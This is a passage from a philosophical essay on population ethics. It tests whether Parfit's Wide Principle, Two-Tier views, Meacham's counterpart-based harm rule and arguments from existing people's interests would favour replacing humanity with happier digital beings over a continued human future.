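| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
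| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he is better off in B, so A is worse than B. Only Harry exists in both B and C, and he is better off in C, so B is worse than C. Only Dick exists in both C and A, and he is better off in A, so C is worse than A. If nothing else matters, each outcome is worse than one of the others, and someone could make three improvements in a row and end up where they started. The Wide Principle implies that the three outcomes are equally good, because in each, one person lives for eighty years and another for sixty.

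Larry Temkin suggests a way to defend the narrow comparisons. On his view, A is worse if only A and B are possible, but if C is also possible, all three are equally good, because each is worse by the same amount for one person. Parfit rejects the idea that how good outcomes are can depend in this way on which others are possible, but he thinks Temkin's idea could work as a claim about acts. When only A and B are possible, Tom could justifiably complain if we chose A. When C is also possible, somebody will have the same complaint whatever we choose, so perhaps none of these complaints is justified and we may choose any of the three.

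Temkin's suggestion doesn't help with Case Three.

| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill | Total years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 70 | 50 | never exists | never exists | 120 |
| E | never exists | 60 | 25 | never exists | 85 |
| F | never exists | never exists | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The narrow principle ranks E above D because Kate gains ten years, and F above E because Ruth gains five. It gives no weight to Mary's seventy years in D, since Mary doesn't exist in E, or to Jill's short life in F. Parfit thinks both rankings should be reversed. If "worse than" is transitive, the principle also implies that D is worse than F, even though the two people in D live 120 years in total and the two other people in F live only forty. Denying transitivity would avoid this implication, but D would still rank below E, and E below F.

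Case Three is a strong objection to relying on narrow comparisons alone. It is less decisive against someone who treats these comparisons as one consideration among several, because they could say that Kate's ten years count for something but Mary's seventy count for more. But they would then have to give weight to how good Mary's life is when the alternative is that she never exists, and would have difficulty giving no weight to the lives of the digital beings.

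### Benefits to each and benefits to all

Parfit came to think that he had made two mistakes in 1984. He had rejected a strong argument merely because its conclusion was implausible, and he had overlooked that "benefiting people more" can mean two things, which differ when the number of people differs. He therefore distinguished three versions of the Wide Principle:

- **Wide Collective Principle:** an outcome is in one way better if the people in it receive a larger sum of benefits between them.
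- **Wide Individual Principle:** an outcome is in one way better if each person in it receives a larger benefit.
- **Wide Dual Principle:** a larger sum makes an outcome better in one way, and a larger benefit to each person makes it better in another.

Parfit prefers the Dual Principle. He thinks one person at a welfare level of 100 is better than ten people at 10, although the total welfare is the same. He also thinks doubling the number of people at 100 is an improvement, although it doesn't make any individual's life better.

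The table applies both measures to the running case. "Successors" are the people who come after the present 8 billion.

| Outcome | Total benefit, relative to Human Future | Benefit to each successor | Average benefit across everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Future | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Gentle Replacement | 556 | 8,000 | about 7,413 |
| Violent Replacement | 556 | 8,000 | about 7,410 |
| Crowded Replacement | 7.4 | 1 | about 1.06 |
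| Empty Ending | 0.44 | no successors | 80 |

Gentle Replacement has a larger total than Human Future and gives each successor a hundred times as much, so it is better on both counts. The Dual Principle also implies that Human Future is better than Empty Ending, because it adds 10 billion lives as good as the lives of people alive now. The principle therefore gives people a reason to continue humanity rather than leave no successors, but a much stronger reason to create the digital beings if they can.

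In Crowded Replacement the two measures conflict. The successors have 12.5 times as much well-being in total as the future humans would, but each has only one-eightieth as much. Parfit discusses a similar choice between a million people at level 1,000 and a hundred billion at level 1, who would receive a hundred times as much in total but a thousandth as much each. He thinks the smaller population is better, because what each person receives matters more here than the total. The same reasoning would favour Human Future over Crowded Replacement.

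Parfit doesn't say exactly how to weigh the two measures against each other. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek report that his unpublished drafts suggest there may be no precise answer. Masny proposes comparing the two ratios. The future humans' lives are 80 times as good as those of their digital rivals, while the digital beings' total benefit is 12.5 times the humans', so Human Future wins. But if there were more than 64 trillion digital beings at level 1, their total would be over 80 times the humans', and Crowded Replacement would win. On total benefit alone, just over 800 billion such beings would be enough. The Repugnant Conclusion therefore requires far more people under the Dual Principle, but it still follows.

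Parfit suggests that great losses in the quality of life might outweigh any gain in total benefits. Masny tests this by supposing that no gain in the total can make up for lives more than ten times worse. He compares 1,000 people at level 100, a million at 10 and a billion at 1. At each step the total is a hundred times greater and lives are only ten times worse, so the larger population can be better. If both steps are improvements, transitivity makes the billion better than the thousand. But the billion's lives are a hundred times worse, so the limit implies that this population can't be better. To keep the limit, Parfit must give up either the transitivity of "better than" or the claim that greater total benefits can outweigh slightly better lives.

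### Who counts as "each person"

The comparisons with Crowded Replacement covered only successors. If "each person" includes the people now alive, it is unclear when an outcome benefits each person more. Masny points out that in Parfit's examples, all lives within an outcome are equally good. If every life in one outcome had to be better than every life in the other, Gentle Replacement would not benefit each person more than Human Future, because 8 billion of the people in Gentle Replacement are still at 80.

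Masny considers a less demanding test, which requires that someone in the first outcome be better off than everyone in the second, and that nobody in the first be worse off than anybody in the second. Gentle Replacement passes this test against Human Future, but Violent Replacement fails because the living are at 40 and everyone in Human Future is at 80. Human Future doesn't pass against Violent Replacement either, so neither of those two is better in terms of what each person gets.

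How much this protects the living depends on how the two parts of the Dual Principle are combined. If outcomes are incomparable overall whenever they are incomparable in one respect, Violent Replacement is neither better nor worse than Human Future. Masny suggests instead ignoring the measure that cannot rank the outcomes and comparing them by the total alone. Violent Replacement is then better than Human Future, and so is Crowded Replacement. The best-off people in Crowded Replacement are the living, at 80, who are exactly as well off as everyone in Human Future, so that measure again cannot rank the outcomes. Masny thinks this might be the best version of the Dual Principle, but whenever the present population is included, it would no longer support Parfit's judgement about vast numbers of poor lives.

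Using average well-being would restore the ranking of Human Future above Crowded Replacement, but Masny shows that it can also favour adding misery. Suppose ten people are at level 100. Adding ten people at 10 raises the total but lowers the average to 55. Adding one person at −100 lowers the total slightly and the average only to about 82. If the larger ratio decides, it is better to add the miserable person than the ten people whose lives are worth living.

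### What we owe to the living

Violent Replacement produces a greater total benefit than Human Future, because the successors' advantage is about 2,500 times the loss to living people. The Wide Principle therefore doesn't protect living people on its own.

One addition would concern acts instead of outcomes. Parfit generalizes from Case Five, the choice between Jack's extra year and Jane's longer life, to suggest two duties that we might have even though fulfilling them can make things go worse. The first is to give some benefits to actual people instead of larger ones to people who would otherwise never exist, and the second is to give some benefits to people alive now instead of larger ones to future people.

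On this view, someone could condemn Violent Replacement as an act while accepting that it leads to a better outcome. Parfit only claims that we ought to give *some* lesser benefits to existing people, so this duty might not hold when the merely possible people would gain 2,500 times as much. A right not to be killed would be a firmer basis for condemning the act. But neither the duty nor the right would make the outcome worse. If a plague halved everyone's life and digital beings then took over, nobody would have violated anyone's rights, and the Wide Principle would still imply that things had gone better than in Human Future.

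A duty to favour existing people also gives no reason to prefer Human Future to Gentle Replacement, since existing people are at 80 in both. In a choice between Human Future and Sweetened Replacement, the duty would add to the case for replacement.

### The Two-Tier View

The other way to protect the living is to give existential benefits less weight in judging outcomes. On this form of the **Two-Tier View**, creating someone with a good life benefits them, but this improves the outcome less than an equal benefit to someone who would exist anyway.

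McMahan explains the appeal of this view by comparing three acts that each give someone a life of 80 years instead of 60. The first causes a longer-lived person to exist instead of a different, shorter-lived one. The second extends the life of a future person who will exist anyway, and the third extends the life of someone already alive. It seems to make no difference whether we help a future person or a present one. Many people also agree with Parfit that it makes no difference whether a medical programme prevents disability in 1,000 future children or causes 1,000 different, non-disabled children to exist instead. Together these judgements imply that replacing a shorter-lived possible person with a longer-lived one is as good as extending an existing person's life. McMahan would rather save the existing person, and he suspects that many others would too.

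To resolve this conflict, McMahan suggests that existential benefits may count for less. If we create the longer-lived person instead of extending the future person's life, the future person can have the "bitter thought" that we could have given them 20 more years at no one's expense. If we extend the future person's life instead, nobody can think this. Bykvist also supports a moderate position on which the benefits of creating people matter, but less than benefits to people who already exist.

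The people killed in Violent Replacement would have bitter thoughts. Nobody would in Gentle Replacement or Human Future, because each successor exists in only one of those two outcomes and the living are equally well off in both. So McMahan's reason for giving existential benefits less weight doesn't favour either of those two outcomes over the other.

The table shows the results for different weights on existential benefits. The living lose nothing in Gentle Replacement and 320 billion units in Violent Replacement. The successors' advantage over the future humans is 799,200 billion units before the discount. The last column gives the loss per living person that would exactly cancel the benefit of creating the next human generation rather than leaving no successors.

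| Weight on existential benefits | Gentle Replacement minus Human Future (billions) | Violent Replacement minus Human Future (billions) | Loss per living person that would cancel the next human generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 799,200 | 798,880 | 100 units |
| 10% | 79,920 | 79,600 | 10 units |
| 1% | 7,992 | 7,672 | 1 unit |
| 0.04% | 319.68 | −0.32 | 0.04 units |
| 0.01% | 79.92 | −240.08 | 0.01 units |

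Any positive weight makes Gentle Replacement better than Human Future. Violent Replacement is worse than Human Future only if the weight is below about 0.04% (320 divided by 799,200). If there were ten times as many digital beings, the weight would have to be below about 0.004%.

On this view, a weight small enough to stop the digital beings' lives from justifying the killing also leaves hardly any reason to create the next human generation. At 0.04%, all 10 billion good human lives would matter no more than a loss of 0.04 units to each living person, or about two weeks of good life. If continuing the human line required a slightly larger sacrifice, Empty Ending would be better.

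One could go further and give comparative benefits complete priority, so that existential benefits only break ties. This would make Violent Replacement worse than Human Future however many digital beings followed. But it would also make an extra second of good life for one living person more important than the whole next generation. And since Gentle Replacement and Human Future are equally good for the living, existential benefits would break the tie in favour of Gentle Replacement.

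McMahan limits the discount further because some existential benefits are partly comparative. If we could create the same person with a life of either 60 or 80 years, getting only 60 would be worse for that person, and he thinks we shouldn't discount the missing 20. Similarly, if engineers could create the same digital being with a life worth either 8,000 or 7,000 units, the missing thousand would count in full. On McMahan's version, the discount reduces the reason to create digital beings, but doesn't justify giving them worse lives than they could have had.

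Parfit rejects the discount. In Case Two, each move gives one person a comparative benefit of twenty years and removes twenty years of existential benefit. If comparative benefits have even slightly more weight, the ranking is again circular. Parfit also answers an apparent argument for the discount. Suppose that either Tom and Dick will each live to 40, or Tom will live to 80 and Dick will never exist. Most people prefer the second outcome, and a Two-Tier View explains this by giving Tom's extra years more weight than Dick's life. Parfit instead explains it by claiming that it's better for the same total to go to fewer people. This explanation requires no discount on existential benefits, but it relies on the Individual Principle and so faces the difficulties that Masny found in applying it.

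### Whether merely possible people have claims

The Wide Principle is about outcomes, but Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, use existential benefits to argue that failing to create people could also wrong them. They are replying to contractualists who accept Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that merely possible people can't give us grounds for rejecting a principle, because if we follow a principle that permits us not to create someone, that person never exists to bear any burden.

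Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. When we leave a possible person out, we ignore the interests they would have had in the outcome where they exist and are glad to be alive. Beard and Kaczmarek deliberately don't claim that never existing is as bad as living a neutral life. Almost everything we do affects who will exist, so if never existing were that bad, almost everything we do would harm someone in the same way as making their life much worse.

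Finneron-Burns also argues that existence is a condition for having interests, not an interest itself. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the relevant interest is in the kind of life a person would have. We would presumably wrong someone by creating them with a terrible life, even though they too must exist to have interests. This is a good answer to the claim that existence can't matter to anyone's interests. It doesn't fully answer Pummer's point, because the miserable person exists and can complain, while the happy person was never created.

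If possible humans do have claims, so do possible digital beings. Contractualists usually compare people's claims one by one rather than adding them up, but this does little to help humans. A principle requiring Human Future would deprive a digital being of a life at 8,000, while one requiring Gentle Replacement would deprive a future human of a life at 80. Even a living person who would lose 40 units in Violent Replacement would have a claim 200 times smaller than a digital being's, unless claims to existential benefits had less weight. Beard and Kaczmarek allow comparative claims to take priority for this kind of reason. In a one-by-one comparison, the living person's claim would come first if existential claims had less than 0.5% of the weight of comparative claims.

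Beard and Kaczmarek also criticise Johann Frick's reasons for being neutral about creating happy people. One, which Frick takes from Broome, is that when we value road safety we ignore the well-being of the survivors' descendants. They point out that this includes descendants who will have bad lives, which neutrality about good lives can't explain. They think we leave descendants out because we know so little about them. When a policy aims to improve future lives, as genetic screening does, we do take those lives into account. Frick could reply that caring how well future people live is compatible with being neutral about whether they exist. But someone who planned to create 100 billion digital beings at 8,000 could not ignore their well-being on the ground that it was unpredictable.

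Beard and Kaczmarek conclude from these arguments only that contractualism doesn't by itself rule out existential claims. In their view, a contractualist can still reject such claims but needs a further reason to do so.

### Limiting "people" to humans

All of these results assume that the Wide Principle counts digital beings as "people". If it counted only humans, Human Future would score 1,440 billion; Gentle Replacement, Crowded Replacement and Empty Ending would each score 640 billion; and Violent Replacement would score 320 billion. This is very close to the ranking a defender of humanity would want.

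In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit introduces the person-affecting idea as a claim about the part of morality "concerned with human well-being". This phrase describes which part of morality he is discussing, and doesn't imply that the well-being of other beings has no importance. *Utilitarianism and Interests* calls the corresponding reasons "individual-affecting" and holds that causing an individual to exist can be good or bad for that individual.

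The argument for existential benefits doesn't depend on the beneficiary being human either. A good life counts because it is good for whoever lives it, and by stipulation the digital beings are conscious persons whose lives are good for them. Parfit's remarks about Nozick's utility monster also count against assuming that humans must come first. He doubts that we can imagine a life millions of times as worth living as our own. But he thinks that if we met a god-like being with such a life, our belief in our right to equality with it might begin to waver.

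Leaving digital beings out would also mean ignoring how well they live, so a future with 100 billion of them at −8,000 would be no worse than one with the same beings at 8,000. To avoid this, someone could count harms to digital beings but not the benefits of creating them, while counting both for humans. They would then need to explain why creating a happy human benefits someone in a way that matters and creating a happy digital being does not. A special loyalty to our own species might explain this, but on Parfit's view such loyalties, like a parent's, affect what we ought to do and not which outcome is better.

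## Comparing successors through counterparts

Parfit's wide principle counts benefits to whoever exists, whether or not the same person would otherwise have been worse off, and so explains why Clare should wait. Other solutions keep the ordinary idea that harming someone makes them worse off than they might have been, but compare each person with someone else who would have existed in their place.

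### Better for whoever fills the role

"My child will be better off if I wait" can be a claim about a particular child (*de re*) or about whoever turns out to be the speaker's child (*de dicto*). Only the *de dicto* claim is true in Clare's case. Caspar Hare thinks that *de dicto* claims can matter morally. On his view, the right comparison is sometimes with how someone else would have fared in your place, even if no one else ever takes it, rather than with how you would have fared under a different choice.

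One of his examples is a safety officer called Tess, whose measures change who has accidents. Most of last year's victims would not have had an accident if she had acted differently, so as individuals they have little reason to thank her. But she did a good job, because last year's victims were healthier than the people who would otherwise have been the victims.

Tess's job explains why she should care about accident victims as a group. Without such an explanation, an improvement for whoever fits a description may be worthless. A mayor who drives the poorest resident out of town makes things better for "the town's poorest resident", since someone less poor now fits the description, but nobody is better off.

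So anyone who applies Hare's idea to replacement has to say which role matters. Gentle Replacement is much better *de dicto* for "the next generation", but nobody in it fills the role of "the next human generation", so there is nothing to compare for that role.

### Meacham's measure of harm

Christopher Meacham (2012), in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, turns a similar idea into a complete rule for choosing. He defines a person's **peak** as the highest level of well-being they have in any available outcome. An outcome harms someone by however much their well-being in it falls below their peak, and its total harm is the sum of these harms to everyone who exists in it. On Meacham's **Harm Minimizing View**, an act is permissible if and only if no other available act does less total harm.

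Meacham assigns a person a level of 0 in outcomes where they don't exist, but only to calculate their peak. If the alternative is never existing, a person at −5 is therefore five units below their peak, while a person at 5 is at their peak. Never existing harms nobody, because an outcome's harm counts only people who exist in it. The rule therefore implies the procreation asymmetry.

It doesn't yet solve the non-identity problem. If Clare's two possible children are different people, each is as well off as they could be in the only outcome where they exist, so neither choice harms anyone.

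### Who is whose counterpart

To deal with this, Meacham draws on the philosopher David Lewis's account of what might have been. According to Lewis, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible person who resembles Bob in the relevant ways is a plumber. That person is Bob's counterpart. Which resemblances are relevant depends on the conversation, and Meacham doesn't want the permissibility of an act to depend on that. He therefore proposes fixed conditions on the counterparts that people in one available outcome have in another:

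1. **One-to-one:** nobody has more than one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share a counterpart.
2. **Match before the choice:** the counterpart of anyone who already exists before the choice is someone who also exists before it and is exactly like them up to that time.
3. **Saturation:** as many people as possible have counterparts.
4. **Minimization:** no other pairing that meets the first three conditions would give the first outcome less harm.

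The second condition pairs living people with themselves. The third pairs as many future people as possible, however little they have in common. The fourth matters when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Suppose one outcome contains one person at welfare level 10, and the other contains two people, at 10 and 5. Pairing the person at 5 with the person in the first outcome would produce five units of harm. Pairing the two people at 10 produces none, so Meacham uses that pairing. The person at 5 then has no counterpart and suffers no harm.

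Clare's two possible children are now counterparts. If she conceives at once, her child lives forty years less than its counterpart would have, so she ought to wait.

### Verdicts on the running case

The table applies Meacham's rule to a choice between Human Future and one other outcome. Harm is in billions of units.

| Alternative to Human Future | Harm in Human Future | Harm in the alternative | What the rule permits |
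| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle Replacement | 79,200 | 0 | Only Gentle Replacement |
| Sweetened Replacement | 79,208 | 0 | Only Sweetened Replacement |
| Violent Replacement | 79,200 | 320 | Only Violent Replacement |
| Crowded Replacement | 0 | 790 | Only Human Future |
| Empty Ending | 0 | 0 | Either |

In the first row, each of the 10 billion future humans has a digital counterpart at 8,000 and so falls 7,920 units short. None of the digital beings falls short, because 10 billion of them have human counterparts at only 80 and the other 90 billion have no counterparts. Having human children is therefore wrong. Sacrifices by the living would hardly affect this, since even if replacement took all 80 units of well-being from every living person, their total loss would be less than a hundredth of the harm in Human Future.

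The same reasoning makes Violent Replacement obligatory if the only alternative is Human Future. This would be true even if the killers created only 41 million digital beings. The same number of future humans would then have digital counterparts, and Human Future would contain about 325 billion units of harm, more than the 320 billion suffered by the victims. A total utilitarian would prefer the killing only if there were more than 140 million digital beings. Meacham's rule requires fewer because it gives no weight to the good lives of the humans who have no digital counterparts.

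Meacham acknowledges that his theory, like standard forms of utilitarianism, leaves out rights, justice and desert. He suggests either explaining away our intuitions about these considerations or building the considerations into the theory's basic notions, as Fred Feldman does when he adjusts well-being for desert. Reversing the verdict on Violent Replacement this way would require lowering each victim's adjusted well-being by more than 9,900 units, the equivalent of over 120 good human lives. An absolute right not to be killed would be simpler, but it would have to override the rule of least harm.

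The rule does much better with Crowded Replacement. Ten billion of the digital beings at level 1 have human counterparts at 80, so each is 79 units below their peak. Creating more beings at level 1 never changes the verdict, whereas Parfit's Dual Principle favors replacement if there are enough of them. Meacham's rule avoids both versions of the Repugnant Conclusion that he distinguishes: the strong one, on which we must choose the vast population with poor lives, and the weak one, on which we may.

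Neither Human Future nor Gentle Replacement contains any harm when compared with Empty Ending, so the rule permits leaving no successors. The rule also forbids Violent Replacement if Empty Ending is the only alternative, because the victims' 320 billion units are then the only harm in either outcome.

### Adding a third option

Suppose people can have human children, create the digital beings or leave no successors. The first outcome, Human Future, contains 79,200 billion units of harm, and the other two contain none. People may therefore create the digital beings or leave no successors, but they may not have human children, even though having children was permissible before anyone could build digital beings.

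Meacham discusses a smaller case of this kind, in which the options are to create nobody, to create someone at 5 or to create the same person at 10. Creating the person at 5 is permissible if the only alternative is to create nobody, but wrong once the third option is available. He thinks that such dependence on the other options is a strength, because it allows his theory to solve what Parfit called the Mere Addition Paradox. The paradox involves three outcomes:

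- **First:** ten people at 10.
- **Second:** ten people at 10 and ten more at 5.
- **Third:** twenty people at 9.

If only two of the outcomes were available, many people would permit either the first or the second, require the third rather than the second, and require the first rather than the third. If these judgements still held when all three outcomes were available, every option would be wrong. Meacham's rule gives the same judgement for each pair. When all three outcomes are available, it selects the first, which contains no harm, while the second contains 40 units of harm and the third contains 10.

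Meacham proves that any theory that keeps these judgements and always leaves something permissible must let permissibility depend on the available options. Parfit accepted such dependence for acts, which are what Meacham's rule is about. But one can accept Meacham's proof and still doubt that the arrival of digital beings should make it wrong to have human children while leaving it permissible to have no successors.

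The objection that Meacham ranks as the strongest also involves three options. One can create nobody, two people at 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9. Whichever pair one creates, someone is one unit below their peak, so the rule requires creating nobody. The rule could forbid a human future in the same way. In one version, all 10 billion future people are at 80, and in another, half are at 90 and half at 75. The first contains 50 billion units of harm and the second 25 billion, so if Empty Ending is also available, it is the only permissible choice, although everyone in either version would have had a good life. The same problem would arise for digital beings if engineers could divide resources among them in two such ways.

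Meacham replies that the result seems odd only because we assume that what is permissible in each two-way choice must remain permissible when all the options are available. Michelle Hutchinson worries that his view almost never permits creating happy people, and that this is because it uses counterparts. In an online reply, Meacham questions whether counterparts are the cause, since the same verdicts follow if the same people would exist in both versions. He also considers leaving future people without counterparts. Parents could then permissibly give a child a life barely worth living when they could have given that same child a great life without sacrificing anything, which he finds hard to reconcile with person-affecting intuitions. If he is right about the role of counterparts, a defender of humanity would have to change how the view measures harm to avoid the problem.

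The rule can also recommend killing people to prevent miserable lives. Suppose humanity lasts for more than 160 further generations, each including 100 million people at −20, and the only alternative is to kill everyone now, halving their lives and leaving no successors. The misery adds up to more than 320 billion units, so the rule requires the killing, no matter how many other people would have been happy.

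Meacham answers a milder version of this objection, about whether to stop having children, much as Roberts does. If we measure harm by each person's expected level, a small risk of misery need not make it wrong to create people. He also thinks that examples about extinction trigger other intuitions, such as a belief in a right to procreate or in the value of the species. In a case that avoids these intuitions, a god can add two people to a happy world, one extremely well off and one whose life falls just short of being worth living. On Meacham's view, adding them is wrong, and he no longer finds this counterintuitive.

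### Limiting counterparts to humans

Someone who wanted to keep Meacham's measure of harm but avoid its verdict against Human Future could require that humans have only human counterparts and digital beings only digital ones. This would give the following results, again in billions of units.

| Alternative to Human Future | Harm in Human Future | Harm in the alternative | What the restricted rule permits |
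| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle Replacement | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Sweetened Replacement | 8 | 0 | Only Sweetened Replacement |
| Violent Replacement | 0 | 320 | Only Human Future |
| Crowded Replacement | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Empty Ending | 0 | 0 | Either |

This gives the living much better protection. It also still forbids creating 100 billion digital beings at welfare level 1 instead of a different 100 billion at 8,000, unlike a theory that gives no weight to digital beings. But it gives no preference to human over digital successors, it no longer rules out Crowded Replacement, and it requires people to end the human line if each living person would gain a single unit of welfare.

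The restriction also conflicts with the main idea of Meacham's proposal. He allows that further "matching" conditions, applied before the fourth, might make the pairings more natural. But if the restriction came after saturation, it would only choose among pairings that already gave as many people as possible a counterpart. In a choice between Human Future and Gentle Replacement, all such pairings match future humans with digital beings, because there is nobody else to match them with. So the restriction would have to come before saturation and limit it.

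This restriction needs a justification, because Meacham intends his theory to cover every being that matters morally, whatever its species. He pairs Clare's first child with her second, even though, on the usual view, one could not have been the other. So even if a human could not have been a digital being, that alone would not rule out comparing them. A defender of the restriction has to explain why a difference in species or material blocks a comparison when a difference in identity does not. They would also have to accept that having ordinary children would be wrong if the alternative to Human Future were 10 billion genetically enhanced humans at 8,000, but permissible if it were 10 billion digital beings at the same level.

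### Whether counterparts explain the harm

A more basic objection is that these comparisons don't identify anyone the choice has harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an "explanatory gap". Parfit could find no familiar moral principle that would make a choice wrong because it is worse for "her child", whoever that is. David Wasserman argues that a hardship may be acceptable for the sake of a life that the particular child could not have had without it. A human at 80 could similarly accept the limits of a human life, since no other life was available to them. Pummer avoids this gap by relying on people's complaints about suffering in their own lives, which don't depend on comparisons with anyone else.

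The encyclopedia also discusses whether views of this kind are person-affecting in name only. Meacham's conditions can be read as picking out people's real counterparts in moral contexts, or as picking out some other relation that plays a similar part in the theory. He concedes that on the second reading one might reasonably call the view "person-affecting-ish", but thinks it would still be interesting if it solved Parfit's problems. He adds that people who reject counterpart theory could use the same method of calculation, though they would have less reason to.

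Meacham's best evidence for saturation is our first reaction to the case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child. We think she could have given "him" a better start by waiting, as if one child had two possible lives. But few people would think of a digital being's life as the better life a human child could have had. Meacham tests a theory of counterparts partly by whether it fits our intuitions about who is who, and by this test his pairings are less plausible for humans and digital beings than for a mother's possible children.

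Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, defends a more literal version of the first reaction. He argues that the criteria for identity across possible worlds are too vague to support the fine distinctions the non-identity problem requires, and that the same child could be born after a different choice. If so, Clare's two possible children might be the same person. But it is much harder to believe that a child of human parents could have been software that engineers wrote.

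A gradual series of changes might make the comparison easier to accept. In "The Ethics of Morphing", Hare argues that because identity across possible situations is so imprecise, wanting things to be better for particular people commits us to weighing gains and losses across different people. An adapted version of the argument could start with a human at welfare level 80, move to someone almost exactly like them at 81, and reach a digital being at 8,000 after 7,920 small changes. At each step, it seems unkind not to prefer that the person be slightly better off. If preferences are transitive, we should prefer the digital being to the human.

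*Anti-Haecceitism and Personal Concerns* (2011) objects that at some point the individual has changed too much to be the person we cared about, and that we may reasonably prefer the last stage at which that person still exists. This is a good reason not to want a friend replaced by a happier stranger. It is a weaker reason not to replace the future humans in Human Future, because nobody yet knows or loves them as individuals. Someone could still refuse to go past the last human in the series, but out of attachment to humanity rather than concern for a particular person.

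## What people now alive lose or gain if humanity is replaced

A person-affecting view can take into account an existing person's attachment to humanity. The running case leaves such attachments out, because it fixes every living person at 80 in both Human Future and Gentle Replacement. In real life, many people would mind being among the last humans. Suppose this lowered each of the 8 billion living people to 70 in Gentle Replacement. Gentle Replacement would then be worse for all of them and better for nobody who exists in both outcomes, so Human Future would be better under the dominance clause.

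But the interests of living people protect a human future only if losing it would harm them more than replacement would benefit them. If replacement also gave each living person 11 units of other benefits, they would be at 81, and the verdict would be the same as for Sweetened Replacement.

### Four reasons against extinction

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong:

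1. Millions of possible people would never exist.
2. Civilization and rational life would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. The end of humanity would be psychologically traumatic.

She concludes that a contractualist can accept only the harm to existing people and the psychological trauma as objections. Merely possible people bear no burden they could object to, and the loss of civilization is not in itself a burden on anyone in particular. A living person devastated by that loss could still object, but the objection would be about trauma.

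The two reasons she excludes would give little support for preferring humans to digital successors anyway. If it is bad to prevent people from being born, choosing Human Future is bad too, because it prevents 100 billion digital lives. Digital beings could also continue rational life and civilization, perhaps for longer than humans would. Someone who thinks only human civilization matters needs a further claim about what makes humanity valuable, such as the one Johann Frick defends.

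The pain and deaths of the victims are strong objections to Violent Replacement. Benefits to digital successors can't make up for the victims' losses, since the victims receive none of them. If every adult came to welcome replacement and agreed to die for it, they might no longer have a complaint, but each would still lose 40 units. A narrow principle about outcomes would still count against killing them, even if a contractualist principle about acts no longer did. Young children couldn't consent, and no one could consent for someone else.

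Psychological trauma is the only one of the four reasons that clearly applies to Gentle Replacement. Some people would grieve because they wanted a child. A digital child might satisfy some of them, but not those who wanted to pass on their genes or go through a pregnancy. Others would fear growing old with nobody to look after them, though machines might well provide that care. Others would be horrified that humanity was ending, and no digital successor could comfort them if they wanted humans to continue.

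If people came to welcome replacement, it would not traumatize them, and this reason against it would disappear. How their attitudes changed might still matter. If a company wore down people's desire for children through years of propaganda, those people could object to the manipulation. But that is an objection to the method, and it wouldn't apply to a generation that changed its mind after careful thought.

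The objection also depends on what well-being is. If only experiences affect well-being, a secret plan to replace humanity would not harm people now alive if it took effect after their deaths. If well-being includes getting what one wants, the plan could make their lives worse even though they never found out. Either way, people who wanted digital successors would lose nothing.

### Scheffler on needing people after us

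In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on future people more than we realise. By "afterlife" he means that other people live on after one's own death. He asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die.

Much of your distress would be for people you love, who would die early. So Scheffler also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but there will be no next generation. He thinks that many activities would still seem less worthwhile. Someone looking for a cancer cure that is decades away would have an obvious reason to stop. Scheffler suspects that the effect would spread to art and scholarship, and perhaps even to everyday pleasures.

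Knowing that we ourselves will die doesn't usually have this effect. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

A person-affecting view can use this argument because the losses fall on people who already exist, and those losses could be large. If people now alive are halfway through their lives, and the remaining half would be only half as good without successors, each person's lifetime welfare falls from 80 units to 60. Across 8 billion people, the total loss is 160 billion units, half the loss in Violent Replacement.

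It's unclear how many people would react as Scheffler expects. In the comments on the forum version of Bostrom's paper about the timing of advanced AI, one reader is confident that practically any elected politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily. Another replies that birth rates are falling worldwide, and cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Falling birth rates and the survey are weak evidence about Scheffler's claim, because people who don't want children may still rely on others having them, and people who judge extinction in the abstract may not have thought about how it would affect their own work.

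Digital successors could meet much of the need that Scheffler describes. Digital mathematicians could build on a human proof, and digital readers could enjoy a human novel. The cancer researcher's work would be less useful, because digital beings don't get cancer. Other projects would depend largely on what the successors cared about. A religious tradition could continue if they believed in it, but not if they merely stored its texts. In this respect, digital beings who loved human culture might be better successors than humans who had forgotten it.

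The need would also be easier to meet if people welcomed replacement. People who were confident that digital beings would take up their projects would have little reason to abandon those projects. Scheffler's argument could be about which activities are worthwhile, not only which ones people feel are worthwhile. If so, people who cheerfully accepted Empty Ending might be mistaken. But digital successors could also supply the value missing from Empty Ending, unless the activities were worthwhile only because humans would continue them.

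### Obligations to past people

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (*Utilitas*, 2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong earlier people who made great sacrifices for posterity, because extinction would make those sacrifices less morally worthwhile. They are responding to the view that such a decision would wrong nobody.

Unlike the objections about trauma, this one could hold even if everybody alive welcomed replacement, because changing our own preferences wouldn't cancel anything we owe the dead.

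The argument could also affect a narrow comparison of outcomes, because the same past people have existed in both. If the end of humanity made the lives of 100 billion past people go worse by a tenth of a unit each, their total loss would be 10 billion units, more than the 8 billion units that the living gain in Sweetened Replacement. This assumes that the end of humanity would lower the well-being of the dead, but one could wrong them without doing that. Many philosophers also doubt that anything can harm people after they have died.

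Whether digital successors would honour these sacrifices depends on what the sacrifices were for. A scientist who worked to preserve knowledge might be glad for any intelligent being to inherit it. A parent who endured hardship so that the family would continue probably had human descendants in mind. Few people in the past considered digital beings, so their intentions may not settle the question.

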